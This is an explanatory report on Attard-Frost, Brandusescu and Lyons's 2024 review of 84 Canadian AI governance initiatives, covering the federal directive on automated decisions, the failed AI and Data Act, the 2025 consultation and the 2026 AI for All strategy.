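# The 2024 review of 84 Canadian AI governance initiatives by Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons

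## What is the study, and what was Canada doing about AI when it was written?

In April 2024 the journal *Government Information Quarterly* published *The governance of artificial intelligence in Canada*, by Blair Attard-Frost, Ana Brandusescu and Kelly Lyons. The article reviews web content about 84 measures that Canada's federal and provincial governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence (AI). Attard-Frost and colleagues found that the measures are mostly programmes, policies and strategic plans, and that they concentrate on industry and innovation, the production and use of technology, AI research and public administration. Few are ethics statements or standards, and few cover social and workforce services, AI education and training, or digital infrastructure.

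Attard-Frost was then a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, and the university's page on her lists Lyons as her supervisor. In a 2024 interview with Justin Hendrix, *Imagining AI Countergovernance*, she described working on Canadian AI policy and how different groups see it, the ethics of AI supply chains, and queer, trans and feminist approaches to AI. She is now an assistant professor of political science at the University of Alberta. According to CIFAR's *Blair Attard-Frost*, she became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2026, two years after the study. The chairs are part of the federal AI strategy, one of the policies in her field.

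Brandusescu, a doctoral student at McGill University, examines how privatization and political power shape AI governance that starts inside government, according to McGill's *Ana Brandusescu* page. In its profile *Ana Brandusescu*, the Balsillie School credits her with the first report to map AI investment in Canada. Lyons is a professor of information with a cross-appointment in computer science. The University of Toronto's *Kelly Lyons* page lists her fields as service science (the study of how services work and create value), knowledge mobilization, data science and software engineering.

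Attard-Frost (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, defines AI governance as practices intended to maximize the benefit and minimize the harm that AI systems cause. States, companies, workers and communities can all practise it. The review covers only federal and provincial initiatives, not those of city governments. An initiative is a government programme, policy, plan, standard or similar measure meant to steer AI. Because the definition of governance includes benefit as well as harm, a fund for AI laboratories counts, as does a binding rule. The 84 initiatives are therefore not all regulations, and in 2024 Canada had many more funding measures than binding rules.

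### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

The oldest and best-known measure is the national AI strategy, a spending programme launched in 2017 with $125 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). Canada was the first country to launch such a strategy. The government chose CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run it. To attract and train researchers, the first phase paid for research chairs at Canadian universities and supported three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Smaller programmes covered the effects of AI on society. The Government of Canada (2022) reported that by June 2022 the strategy had recruited over 100 top researchers as chairs, half of them international, and the institutes had trained more than 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows.

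The second phase began that month, with about $443 million from the 2021 federal budget. In Attard-Frost's view, it put more emphasis on developing particular sectors of the economy. The technology news site BetaKit described the change as a move from research to commercialization and standardization, while still attracting talent.

The budget only partly supports that description. The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads on AI, divides the money into three categories. Commercialization, the large new element, received $185 million: $60 million for the three institutes to help companies adopt AI, and $125 million for the Global Innovation Clusters, which back smaller firms and draw in private investment. Talent and research remained the biggest item at $248 million, more than half the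 total, including $40 million for computing capacity. Standards received $8.6 million, about 2 percent.

### Who can set rules for whom

Which rules apply to an AI system in Canada depends partly on whether the matter is federal or provincial. The usual summary, given by Casovan, Piovesan and Pascu in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, is that the federal government sets national AI standards and policies, and the provinces handle more local issues such as data privacy. This simplifies the division, since a federal statute also governs how businesses handle personal information, and both levels have human rights laws that apply to AI.

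In 2022, the federal government tabled a bill to regulate AI companies directly. It would regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems", according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022).

It also matters whether a business or a government body uses the system. Governments are heavy users of AI. Researchers writing in Western News (2024) cited a register of 303 AI applications within government agencies in Canada. Each government can set rules for its own departments without passing a law, and the federal government did this years before it proposed anything comparable for companies.

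### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Those internal rules are the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat put into force in 2019. The Secretariat is the central body that issues administrative rules to federal departments. In April 2024, the directive covered any system, tool or statistical model that a department used to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

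The directive covers even simple rules-based programs if they help an official decide, including when the official makes the final decision. It does not cover an AI tool that translates documents for staff, because the tool isn't used to decide anything about a client. It also leaves out systems still in testing and bodies that answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General. An earlier text, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021), excluded national security systems and applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020.

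Before a system within scope goes into use, the senior official responsible for the programme completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines the required safeguards. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, consulting lawyers, monitoring results and telling people how they can challenge a decision. Others become stricter as the level rises. The table shows the main safeguards as of April 2024 beside the score bands in the current questionnaire.

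| Impact level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

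(A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.)

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has lengthened the questionnaire in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* since the study appeared. In spring 2024 the questionnaire had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. By May 2026 it had 65 and 41.

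In the 2026 version, the risk questions carry up to 169 points, including 55 for the data the system uses and 52 for its likely impact on people and ecosystems. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points has 15 percent deducted from its risk score, while one that earns less gets no credit.

A project that scores 90 points for risk has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the project drops to Level II. Under the 2024 safeguards, a human would then no longer have to make the final decision, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system. For projects near a boundary, a department's rating of its own precautions can therefore determine which safeguards apply.

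Departments rate themselves. Under the instructions, they choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on a risk question, not knowing counts as low risk. As some check on this, departments must publish their assessments, complete a second one before launch, and keep it up to date afterwards. The law firm Osler points out that the duty to comply falls on the department, not the software supplier. The directive affects suppliers indirectly, since the government must keep the right to access and test proprietary systems. Penalties for breaking the rules are also internal to government.

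### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Businesses had no equivalent obligations. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which ISED drafted, would have created them. The government tabled it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law for the private sector. The bill was still before Parliament when the study came out, and it died in January 2025.

AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left defining the term to later regulations. ISED's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in 2023 to explain the plan, lists factors officials would weigh, including how severe the possible harm is, how many people the system affects, whether they can realistically opt out, and whether another law already deals with the risk. Its examples are systems that screen people for jobs or credit, biometric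 identification systems, recommendation systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving software.

A company responsible for such a system would have had to identify, assess and reduce two kinds of risk before release. The first was harm to individuals, meaning physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. The second was biased output, defined as unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Damage to an ecosystem does not fit easily into either category, though the government's questionnaire for its departments covers it.

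The duties would have followed the system from one company to the next, as a case in the companion document illustrates:

- A university researcher publishes a model. The researcher has no duties, because this is not commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete AI system.
- Firm A trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system. It must test the system, take measures to make it safe and fair, and give buyers documentation.
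- Firm B buys the system and runs it. It must check that its use respects the limits Firm A documented, and monitor the results. If the system causes harm, Firm B is liable under AIDA only if it failed in these operating duties.

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would have enforced the law, supported by a new AI and Data Commissioner. The minister could demand records, order an independent audit, or order a company to stop using a system where harm was imminent. Companies that broke the rules would have faced administrative penalties or, in serious cases, prosecution. The bill would also have created three crimes, punishable by a fine or imprisonment: using unlawfully obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm, and releasing a system to defraud the public. The minister responsible for enforcement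 had also announced the second phase of the AI strategy, in the same month as the bill.

AIDA covered only the private sector. A summary on the legal website Mondaq lists federal government institutions among its exclusions, which left the directive as the main AI-specific check on federal departments. Much of the bill was also still unsettled in early 2024. The companion document allowed at least two years for consultation and regulations after the bill became law, and the minister was still discussing amendments with the House of Commons industry committee in a November 2023 letter (ISED, 2023).

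In the meantime, companies had to follow general laws on privacy, product safety and human rights. There was also a voluntary code of practice for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The AI Governance Tracker, a third-party website, describes the code as an interim measure ahead of AIDA.

### Ontario's principles and the federal standards work

Judging by Ontario, the provinces were at an earlier stage in governing their own use of AI. In *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, the provincial government presented six Beta Principles for Ethical Use of AI, intended to align "data-enhanced technologies" in government programmes and services with ethical values. Principles of this kind have no scoring system or fixed safeguards. Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies came under a binding directive only in December 2024, after the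 study.

In 2019 the Standards Council of Canada, the federal body for standardization, set up a collaborative to plan standards for data governance. This led to the council's *Canadian data governance standardization roadmap* (2021). About 220 experts from government, industry, universities, civil society and Indigenous organizations took part, according to the AI Governance Tracker's entry on the council's AI program. The group later widened its remit to AI. The $8.6 million from the strategy's second phase supported the council's work on AI standards and on ways to assess whether products meet them.

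In January 2023 the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), a research centre at the University of Toronto, wrote a white paper to help the collaborative choose its priorities, including which uses of AI most needed standards. Lyons became an associate director of the institute in July 2023 and was its interim director when the study appeared.

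## What did the review find, and how much can a count of 84 initiatives show?

Attard-Frost and colleagues used content analysis to compare measures as different as a research fund and a set of rules for officials. They sorted web content about the 84 initiatives by intervention type (such as a programme, policy or standard) and governance area (such as AI research or public administration), and looked for patterns and gaps. This account is based on the study's abstract and on slides that Attard-Frost presented in September 2024.

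Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and Lyons call their work a semi-systematic review. A University of North Dakota library guide describes this as an overview of a research area that can identify themes or gaps, based on a less thorough search than a full systematic review. The 84 initiatives are therefore a broad collection, but probably not everything Canadian governments were doing about AI.

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal rules for departments, can illustrate the sorting, though the placement here is an example and not the authors' own coding. The directive is a policy by intervention type. It fits best under public administration by governance area, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the directive aims to reduce risks to clients and institutions and to make government decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable.

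Even this fairly easy case takes some judgement, and choices like the following change the totals. The directive also requires departments to test systems for bias and, with some exceptions, to release source code that the government owns, so a coder could also file it under technology production and use. It requires training courses for employees at the two higher impact levels, but few coders would file it under AI education and training for that reason. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that goes with the directive, could count as part of the directive or as a separate initiative.

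### The pattern across the 84 initiatives

The main result is a contrast between what governments do often and what they do seldom:

| | Most of the focus | Relatively little focus |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention type | Programmes, policies, strategic plans | Ethics statements, standards |
| Governance area | Industry and innovation; technology production and use; AI research; public administration | Social and workforce development services; AI education and training; digital infrastructure |

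The abstract also lists four challenges for national AI governance: evaluating the outcomes of initiatives, public trust and participation, "AI impact representation", and national unification. The third seems to mean the range of AI's effects that an initiative considers, since Attard-Frost recommends in the slides that policymakers account for a greater variety of effects.

These four challenges differ from the gaps in the table, which are categories with few initiatives, such as standards. Any of the 84 initiatives might include or lack participation, whatever its category. Attard-Frost and colleagues present the challenges as areas where researchers and practitioners have opportunities to act, and citing them as counted results would be a mistake.

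### What a count leaves out

In a count of initiatives, the $125 million first phase of the national AI strategy counts the same as a page of ethical principles. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) addresses the same problem in climate policy. It separates policy density, the number of instruments, from policy intensity, which depends on their content, including their objectives, scope, budget and implementation. The pattern found in the Canadian review is mainly about density.

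The number of policies can be a poor guide to their strength. In *Unpacking China's climate policy mixes shows a disconnect*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 358 climate policies that China's central government adopted between 2016 and 2022, and found that more policies did not mean stronger action. China's fairly balanced mix of regulatory, economic and informational instruments did not guarantee strong action either. Similarly, filling the Canadian gaps with more ethics statements and standards would even out the mix of instruments without necessarily strengthening AI governance.

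A category with few initiatives can also contain a very large one. Digital infrastructure was among the neglected areas, but the government committed $2 billion to computing capacity for AI in the 2024 federal budget, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). That is 16 times the budget of the national strategy's first phase. The plan has three main parts, so it would add one to three entries to a list of 84.

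In other cases, spending is consistent with the number of initiatives. Standards attracted few initiatives and received only about 2 percent of the budget for the strategy's second phase. In The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in April 2024, a research team reported that only 4 percent of a new $2.4 billion federal package for AI was for AI's social impacts, including help for workers who might lose their jobs. That share fits the finding about social and workforce services, but it is still about $96 million, more than three-quarters of what the strategy's whole first phase cost.

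Web content is also weak evidence of what governments have done, because it mostly describes what they intend to do. Under the strategy's second phase, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada was to provide computing capacity for AI researchers. Evaluators at ISED found that most of the project's activities were delayed by one to two years. The funding agreement allowed the alliance to spend $618,628 in 2022–23, but it spent nothing. Anyone who coded the project from its public description that year would have recorded it as an ordinary computing programme.

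The directive raises the same difficulty. It had been in force for five years when the researchers writing in The Conversation found 18 published impact assessments. Dividing 18 by the 303 AI applications in their register would not give a compliance rate, because many of them may fall outside the directive's scope. But 18 is still a small number, and coders who sorted the directive by type and area would have had no reason to notice it.

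The format governments choose also affects what they publish. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the federal government's register of AI systems, released in November 2025. The entries cover technical capabilities and efficiency in some detail but contain much less about the discretion and training of the staff who use the systems, or how those staff handle uncertain results. The register describes systems rather than policies, but a review of web content has the same limitation because it can cover only what governments have put online.

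The count also depends on the rule for what to include. *Climate policy ambition* compares three public databases of climate policies. All three show growth, but they differ on how much policy expanded and which sectors it covered, because they include different types of policy. A search for AI initiatives would probably miss a general retraining programme that never mentions AI, even though the programme may well help workers whom AI displaces. Such omissions could explain some of the apparent neglect of workforce services, though probably not all of it.

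Even so, the count is good evidence of where Canadian governments had chosen to act explicitly on AI, which helps in deciding which areas to study more closely. To judge whether an area with few initiatives needs more, a reader would need evidence about the strength of the existing ones and the problems they are meant to solve.

### The argument that governments favour industry

In the slides, Attard-Frost builds an argument on the study:

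1. The 84 initiatives strongly prioritize industrial development, support for innovation, and the production and adoption of technology.
2. They often assume that the economic gains from AI in industry will spread to all of society.
3. No clear evidence indicates that widespread adoption of AI will bring such broad benefits.
4. AI governance therefore needs a stronger focus on public participation, to counterbalance the priority on industry.

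The count only partly supports the first step. The slide leaves out AI research and public administration, which are also among the four areas with the most attention. An initiative that intervenes in industry may also restrain it. AIDA, for example, would plausibly share a category with funds that help companies sell AI.

Other evidence makes the step more convincing. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that even AIDA was closely tied to economic development. ISED, which drafted the bill, also has a mandate to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive. They think a department with both jobs will favour promotion over accountability. Brandusescu had earlier examined federal AI funding instead of counting measures. She found that the money had gone mainly to a few startups and universities, and had mostly benefited research projects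 with ties to the private sector, as The Logic reported in *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group*.

Examples of the assumption in the second step are easy to find. *Canada AI Strategy*, a summary by George Washington University's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, describes a hope in the 2017 strategy that research discoveries would eventually bring social and economic benefits as companies and public bodies adopted them. The preamble to Bill C-27 linked trust in the data-driven economy to its growth and to "a more inclusive and prosperous Canada". In the foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in 2026, the minister responsible for AI promises an "economy for all" in which workers and smaller firms widely adopt AI.

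However, governments did not leave the spread of benefits entirely to the market. The three national AI institutes had a target of drawing 30 percent of their trainees from "equity-deserving groups", the federal term for groups that face barriers to equal opportunity. ISED found that the share was over 50 percent. The 2026 foreword also includes a promise to protect children, citizens and democracy. Attard-Frost's wording, that initiatives "often" make the assumption, seems about right.

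The third step does not come from the 84 initiatives, since a review of governments' aims cannot show who gains from AI. The ISED evaluation has some evidence of gains among organizations that received money through the Global Innovation Clusters, 83 percent of which reported greater efficiency and half of which reported more revenue. But these are the recipients' own reports, and they do not show what happened to workers, customers and everyone else. The cluster projects were expected to create 562 jobs by 2025–26, while the evaluators' survey suggested they had created about 162 so far.

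There was also little adoption to study, since only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, according to the evaluation. Attard-Frost's statement was therefore reasonable when she made it, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to show that the gains will stay within the industry. Brandusescu and Sieber make that stronger claim, contending that AI's benefits disproportionately favour the AI industry. They point to earlier technologies, whose gains reached most people only when societies changed how they shared those gains. That history is a good reason to doubt that AI's benefits will spread automatically, though AI may turn out differently.

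The fourth step of the argument proposes participation as a remedy. Brandusescu and Sieber also recommend accountability mechanisms and stronger rights for workers. The case for participation is based on another observation in Attard-Frost's slides, that government and industry often develop AI policy together while affected communities and workers are often at the margins. If that is the problem, including those groups is a natural response, but whether it works depends a good deal on how governments do it.

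Attard-Frost cites Wilson's *Public engagement and AI* (2022), a content analysis of 16 national AI strategies. Wilson found that governments commonly endorsed public engagement but rarely mentioned specific ways to carry it out. The values behind engagement also fitted easily with the private-sector values in the strategies, which makes it harder to see engagement as a counterweight to the private sector. A government can add more language about engagement without changing its priorities. Like the Canadian review, Wilson's study is based on official texts, so it cannot show how consultations went in practice.

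Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, looked more directly at what governments did, examining 68 countries and the European Union, 43 of which had an AI strategy by October 2022. Eighteen governments tried to involve their citizens in developing the strategy, and only four showed how public comments had changed it. Canada was not among the 18. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, the Canadian government did not consult the public on its 2017 strategy, but it did consult them on the Digital Charter, its statement of principles for the digital economy.

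Participation in the Digital Charter consultation, for example, did little to offset economic priorities. According to Brandusescu and Sieber, ISED held 30 round tables with 580 participants in 2018 and structured them around its vision of making Canada "a nation of innovators". The overall sentiment was that Canada could fall behind other countries.

A much larger consultation for the new national strategy followed in October 2025. More than 11,000 Canadians took part, 35 percent of them from IT, technology and cybersecurity, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*. This figure alone does not show that industry dominated, because people who work in technology do not necessarily share their employers' interests. But the consultation lasted only a month, and the law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour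 those with time and resources. Civil society groups, small businesses and people with full workloads find them especially hard to meet, and these groups include many of the people Attard-Frost wants governments to hear from.

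## What did the authors recommend, and what has been done since?

In the slides, Attard-Frost lists the study's seven recommendations, three for researchers and four for policymakers and public servants. In plain words:

1. Researchers should study what Canada's AI governance initiatives achieve.
2. Researchers should study what undermines public trust in the initiatives.
3. Researchers should study whether the range of AI's effects that an initiative considers changes its results.
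4. Officials should set success measures for initiatives and regularly publish the outcomes.
5. Officials should work more directly with the public to design and carry out initiatives.
6. Officials should account for more kinds of AI impact.
7. Officials should launch a new initiative to make the national approach more unified.

Outsiders can hardly study outcomes that governments don't measure or publish, so the research agenda depends partly on what officials do. The federal government has since taken steps related to all four recommendations for officials, though not necessarily because of the study.

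Many of those steps are in AI for All, the national strategy released on June 4, 2026. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had first promised it by the end of 2025, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*. The strategy includes $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). Its six pillars are skills, adoption, computing infrastructure and research talent, the growth of Canadian AI companies, international alliances, and the protection of Canadians and democracy.

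### Success measures and published results

Under AI for All, ISED aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, help create 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031, and provide up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements. The adoption target is ambitious because it requires a rise of more than 5 percentage points a year, while businesses' own plans implied a rise of 2.5 points in the year to mid-2026.

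It would be hard to tell whether the government had met the jobs target, because ISED promises "up to" 250,000 jobs in one passage and projects "over" 250,000 in another. A total of 240,000 could therefore count as either success or failure. Half of the 90,000 opportunities are to come from student placements and a summer jobs programme, and counting them would not show whether they led to careers.

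The targets also barely cover trust, which ISED calls the "north star" of the strategy. ISED cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, but sets no target for improving that ranking or reducing harm from AI.

ISED promises to review and update the plan and to track AI's social and economic effects through Statistics Canada. It does not commit to publishing progress against the targets, although members of its expert task force had asked for transparent goal tracking. Conservatives and independent experts called the plan "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The government may still publish results, as ISED did in its 2025 evaluation of the previous strategy.

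The other main development was the federal AI Register of November 2025. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, status, data sources, developer and results. Das and colleagues studied the register in a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They counted the answers in the standard fields, then coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the technology, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of staff.

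The 409 systems came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 44 percent were still in development and 39 percent were in use. Departments had built 43 percent themselves and obtained 38 percent from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the system's data practices.

About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees, but some of these also affect other people. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

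Das and colleagues found thin coverage of training and uncertainty. They also found that few systems had a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, though the directive that requires one would not apply to some of them. Chinook, a tool used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, did not appear by name. The immigration department may have left it out or listed it under another name.

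The percentages come directly from the register, but the findings about omissions depend more on the researchers' judgement. One researcher did the initial coding and the others discussed it, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. They also studied only the register entries, so a department may train its staff well without saying so in its entry.

The register makes government AI much more visible, but it only partly meets the recommendation. Many entries describe hoped-for results, such as a smaller workload. One department hoped its tool would cut processing time by at least half. To show outcomes, departments would need to publish what happened after they introduced the systems.

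### Working directly with the public

In the October 2025 consultation on the new strategy, ISED ran an online survey with 26 questions on eight themes and received about 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 respondents. It called this the largest public consultation in its history. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people, mostly from business and universities, who wrote 32 reports.

About 83 percent of survey respondents took part as individuals. The 35 percent share for IT, technology and cybersecurity on ISED's website is misleading because it covers only the 1,860 participants who named a sector. The 645 people in that category were about 6 percent of all respondents.

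Over 150 individuals and organizations signed an open letter asking Solomon to extend the consultation deadline, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. According to Scassa, the signatories noted that the task force had no civil society groups or human rights experts, and considered the survey questions biased towards particular outcomes. They said they would boycott the process, and some then organized their own People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until March 15, 2026.

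Black academics separately protested that the task force had no Black members, and the government then added a Black law student. Task force members were originally supposed to finish within a month, but their reports came out only in February 2026, while the public got no extension.

In the opinion article *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost argued that many survey questions required specialized knowledge. Respondents answered fewer than six of the 26 questions on average, which is consistent with this argument, but some may have chosen only the topics that interested them.

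ISED's analysis of the answers caused a second dispute. The department published its summary on February 2, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). ISED used survey software and four language models to produce it: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and some of the summary's text came directly from them. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and ISED reported that the system categorized at least 90 percent of responses correctly. ISED also consulted outside researchers about the method. It considered the result thorough and unbiased, and said the work took months less than it would have with traditional methods.

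Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a place in large consultations, but argued that outsiders could not assess this analysis. ISED had not published its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or its procedures for human review, and had not explained why it needed four models. It had not said whether it removed personal information before processing, and respondents could not opt out. Three of the four models came from American companies, although ISED had described its approach as "Canadian-centred".

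Even at the 90 percent rate, the models could have miscategorized up to about 6,500 answers. If the errors were spread evenly, the main themes would probably still be clear, but unusual views could be lost if the models miscategorized them more often. ISED said it had refined its search for minority opinions, but did not say how well this worked.

Attard-Frost also objected that the summary combined incompatible demands, such as robust regulation and rapid adoption, without showing how common each was. The law professor Michael Geist analysed the task force reports with two language models and got results that differed from ISED's. Scassa reports that Geist thought the department had softened its findings to suggest a consensus. She noticed a similar shift within the summary, where respondents had called for "strict regulation" and penalties but the conclusion emphasized certification, audits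 and literacy programmes. Her criticism is a little too strong, since ISED also listed strict liability laws in the conclusion.

Scassa credits the department for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the raw responses and task force reports. That decision allowed Geist to check the results, and Scassa thinks it should become standard practice.

More people took part in the survey than in the Digital Charter round tables of 2018, but they could not question officials, discuss trade-offs or comment on a draft. In AI for All, Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices of those who took part, but the strategy does not connect particular measures to their submissions. ISED also calls for Canadians to have a "meaningful voice" in debates about AI, without creating a new forum. Attard-Frost has since proposed national town halls and a white paper that the public could comment on before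 the government drafts a law.

### Accounting for more kinds of impact

When he launched the AI for All strategy, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the question was whether AI would improve the lives of all Canadians "or benefit only a few" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The strategy covers labour, the environment, Indigenous peoples and rights, but its commitments in these areas vary widely.

Labour gets the most attention. ISED promises technology that supports workers instead of displacing them, mid-career training, and help for sectors that employ many women and that AI may disrupt early. New workforce alliances are meant to bring unions, employers and governments together to identify skills gaps. ISED also wants workers to help shape how their workplaces adopt AI, but it doesn't propose requiring employers to consult them.

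ISED promises to link new data centres to clean energy, "robust environmental standards" and benefits for local communities. It points out that more than 83 percent of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. The partnerships it is negotiating would provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and could eventually reach 2.3 gigawatts. The strategy sets no limits on the data centres' energy use, water use or emissions, and its lists of key actions do not include the environmental standards.

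The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) collected first-day reactions to the strategy. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University and member of the Alexis Nakota Sioux First Nation, cited Wonder Valley, a large data centre planned in Alberta. Under current plans it would run on natural gas, and the provincial government exempted it from an environmental impact assessment. Pawlick-Potts wants the federal government to intervene. The case is a useful test of the promise, though ISED does not present Wonder Valley as part of its strategy.

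ISED promises to support Indigenous-led AI projects, mainly by building on existing language programmes, and to support self-determination over how AI is built and used in Indigenous contexts. The AI governance researcher Maroussia Lévesque welcomed this but noted that the measures had no specific funding. By comparison, a programme to help Canadian creators use AI received $50 million. Pawlick-Potts objected that the strategy treats Indigenous peoples as participants in AI development and does not acknowledge that much of the new infrastructure will be on treaty land.

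On rights, the government plans new laws on consumer privacy and online safety, including protection against sexual deepfakes and unsafe chatbots. It will also spend $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. But the strategy does not contain the term "human rights", as the lawyer Cynthia Khoo pointed out in The Walrus.

ISED acknowledges that AI will make consequential decisions about hiring, lending and healthcare, but none of its key actions would give people a general right to understand and challenge those decisions. Lévesque considers such a right a basic part of an AI law. The promised privacy law might cover some of these decisions, but Riehl reported few details about it. CP24 (2026) also found that the plan lacked detail on how it would protect Canadians from AI's possible harms.

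The strategy therefore covers a wide range of impacts, as the study recommended. Its economic commitments usually include amounts and deadlines, but most of those on the environment and Indigenous peoples include neither.

### A more unified national approach

AI for All comes closest to the unifying initiative that the study recommended. It combines research, skills, infrastructure, safety and business support in one plan. But it is a federal plan, in which provinces appear mainly as partners in AI education and holders of valuable data. ISED proposes no joint body or agreement for aligning provincial rules with federal ones.

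In The Walrus, Attard-Frost praised the strategy for trying to connect so many policy issues but warned that it could make regulation more fragmented. The government plans a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, more work on standards, and measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content. As far as she could tell, companies would not have to comply with any of them. Provinces and industries would then fill the gap with their own policies and standards, so a company operating across Canada would face different expectations in different places. She thought AIDA, the federal AI bill that died in 2025, had many flaws but at least specified some clear requirements for companies.

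Others made similar criticisms in National Magazine's *Canada’s AI strategy*. The technology lawyer Brent Arnold argued that regulating AI through several laws on related subjects would leave businesses with conflicting duties. Scassa recalled that Solomon had promised regulation that was "light, tight and right", and thought the government had only made it light.

The warning is plausible, and the magazine cites American states that have passed their own AI laws without a federal one. But a federal statute would not have removed all the differences, since AIDA would have left provinces free to make rules for their own public services. It is too early to say whether the strategy has increased fragmentation, because it is only six months old and the promised privacy and safety laws could create some common rules.

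The strategy also has defenders, including David Lametti, a former justice minister who is now Canada's ambassador to the United Nations. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, he explained that Canada is building its own computing capacity, legislating against specific harms and joining coalitions on particular issues instead of passing a single AI law. He described AIDA as "edging more towards the European model".

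AIDA's history somewhat supports the change. The government tabled the bill a few months before ChatGPT came out, and by late 2023 it was proposing amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Laws about specific harms may stay useful longer because they don't have to define AI so broadly, but they can leave new harms uncovered.

Lametti's other main concern is dependence on American technology companies. He sees the "real digital divide" as the gap in computing power between a few companies and every government. Meta alone has committed $13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed $2 billion to computing capacity. Although a domestic AI law would do little to close that gap, building domestic computing capacity would not give companies consistent rules, so this part of Lametti's case does little to answer Attard-Frost's warning.

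Ashley Casovan, who leads the AI governance centre of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, told National Magazine that the strategy "provides good direction". She praised its investment in talent, its priorities, its international partnerships and its focus on people. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *The Global Significance of Canada’s New AI Strategy*, recommend the strategy's emphasis on the rule of law to other middle powers. That emphasis is hard to reconcile with Attard-Frost's description of a largely voluntary system. Much depends on whether Parliament passes the promised laws and how strong they are.

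In October 2026 the government also launched the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Its 13 members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Prime Minister Mark Carney will "play an active role" in setting its agenda (Karadeglija, 2026, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory*). The council will advise on carrying out and updating AI for All, including on adoption, infrastructure, safety and the protection of democracy (Dino, 2026, *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*).

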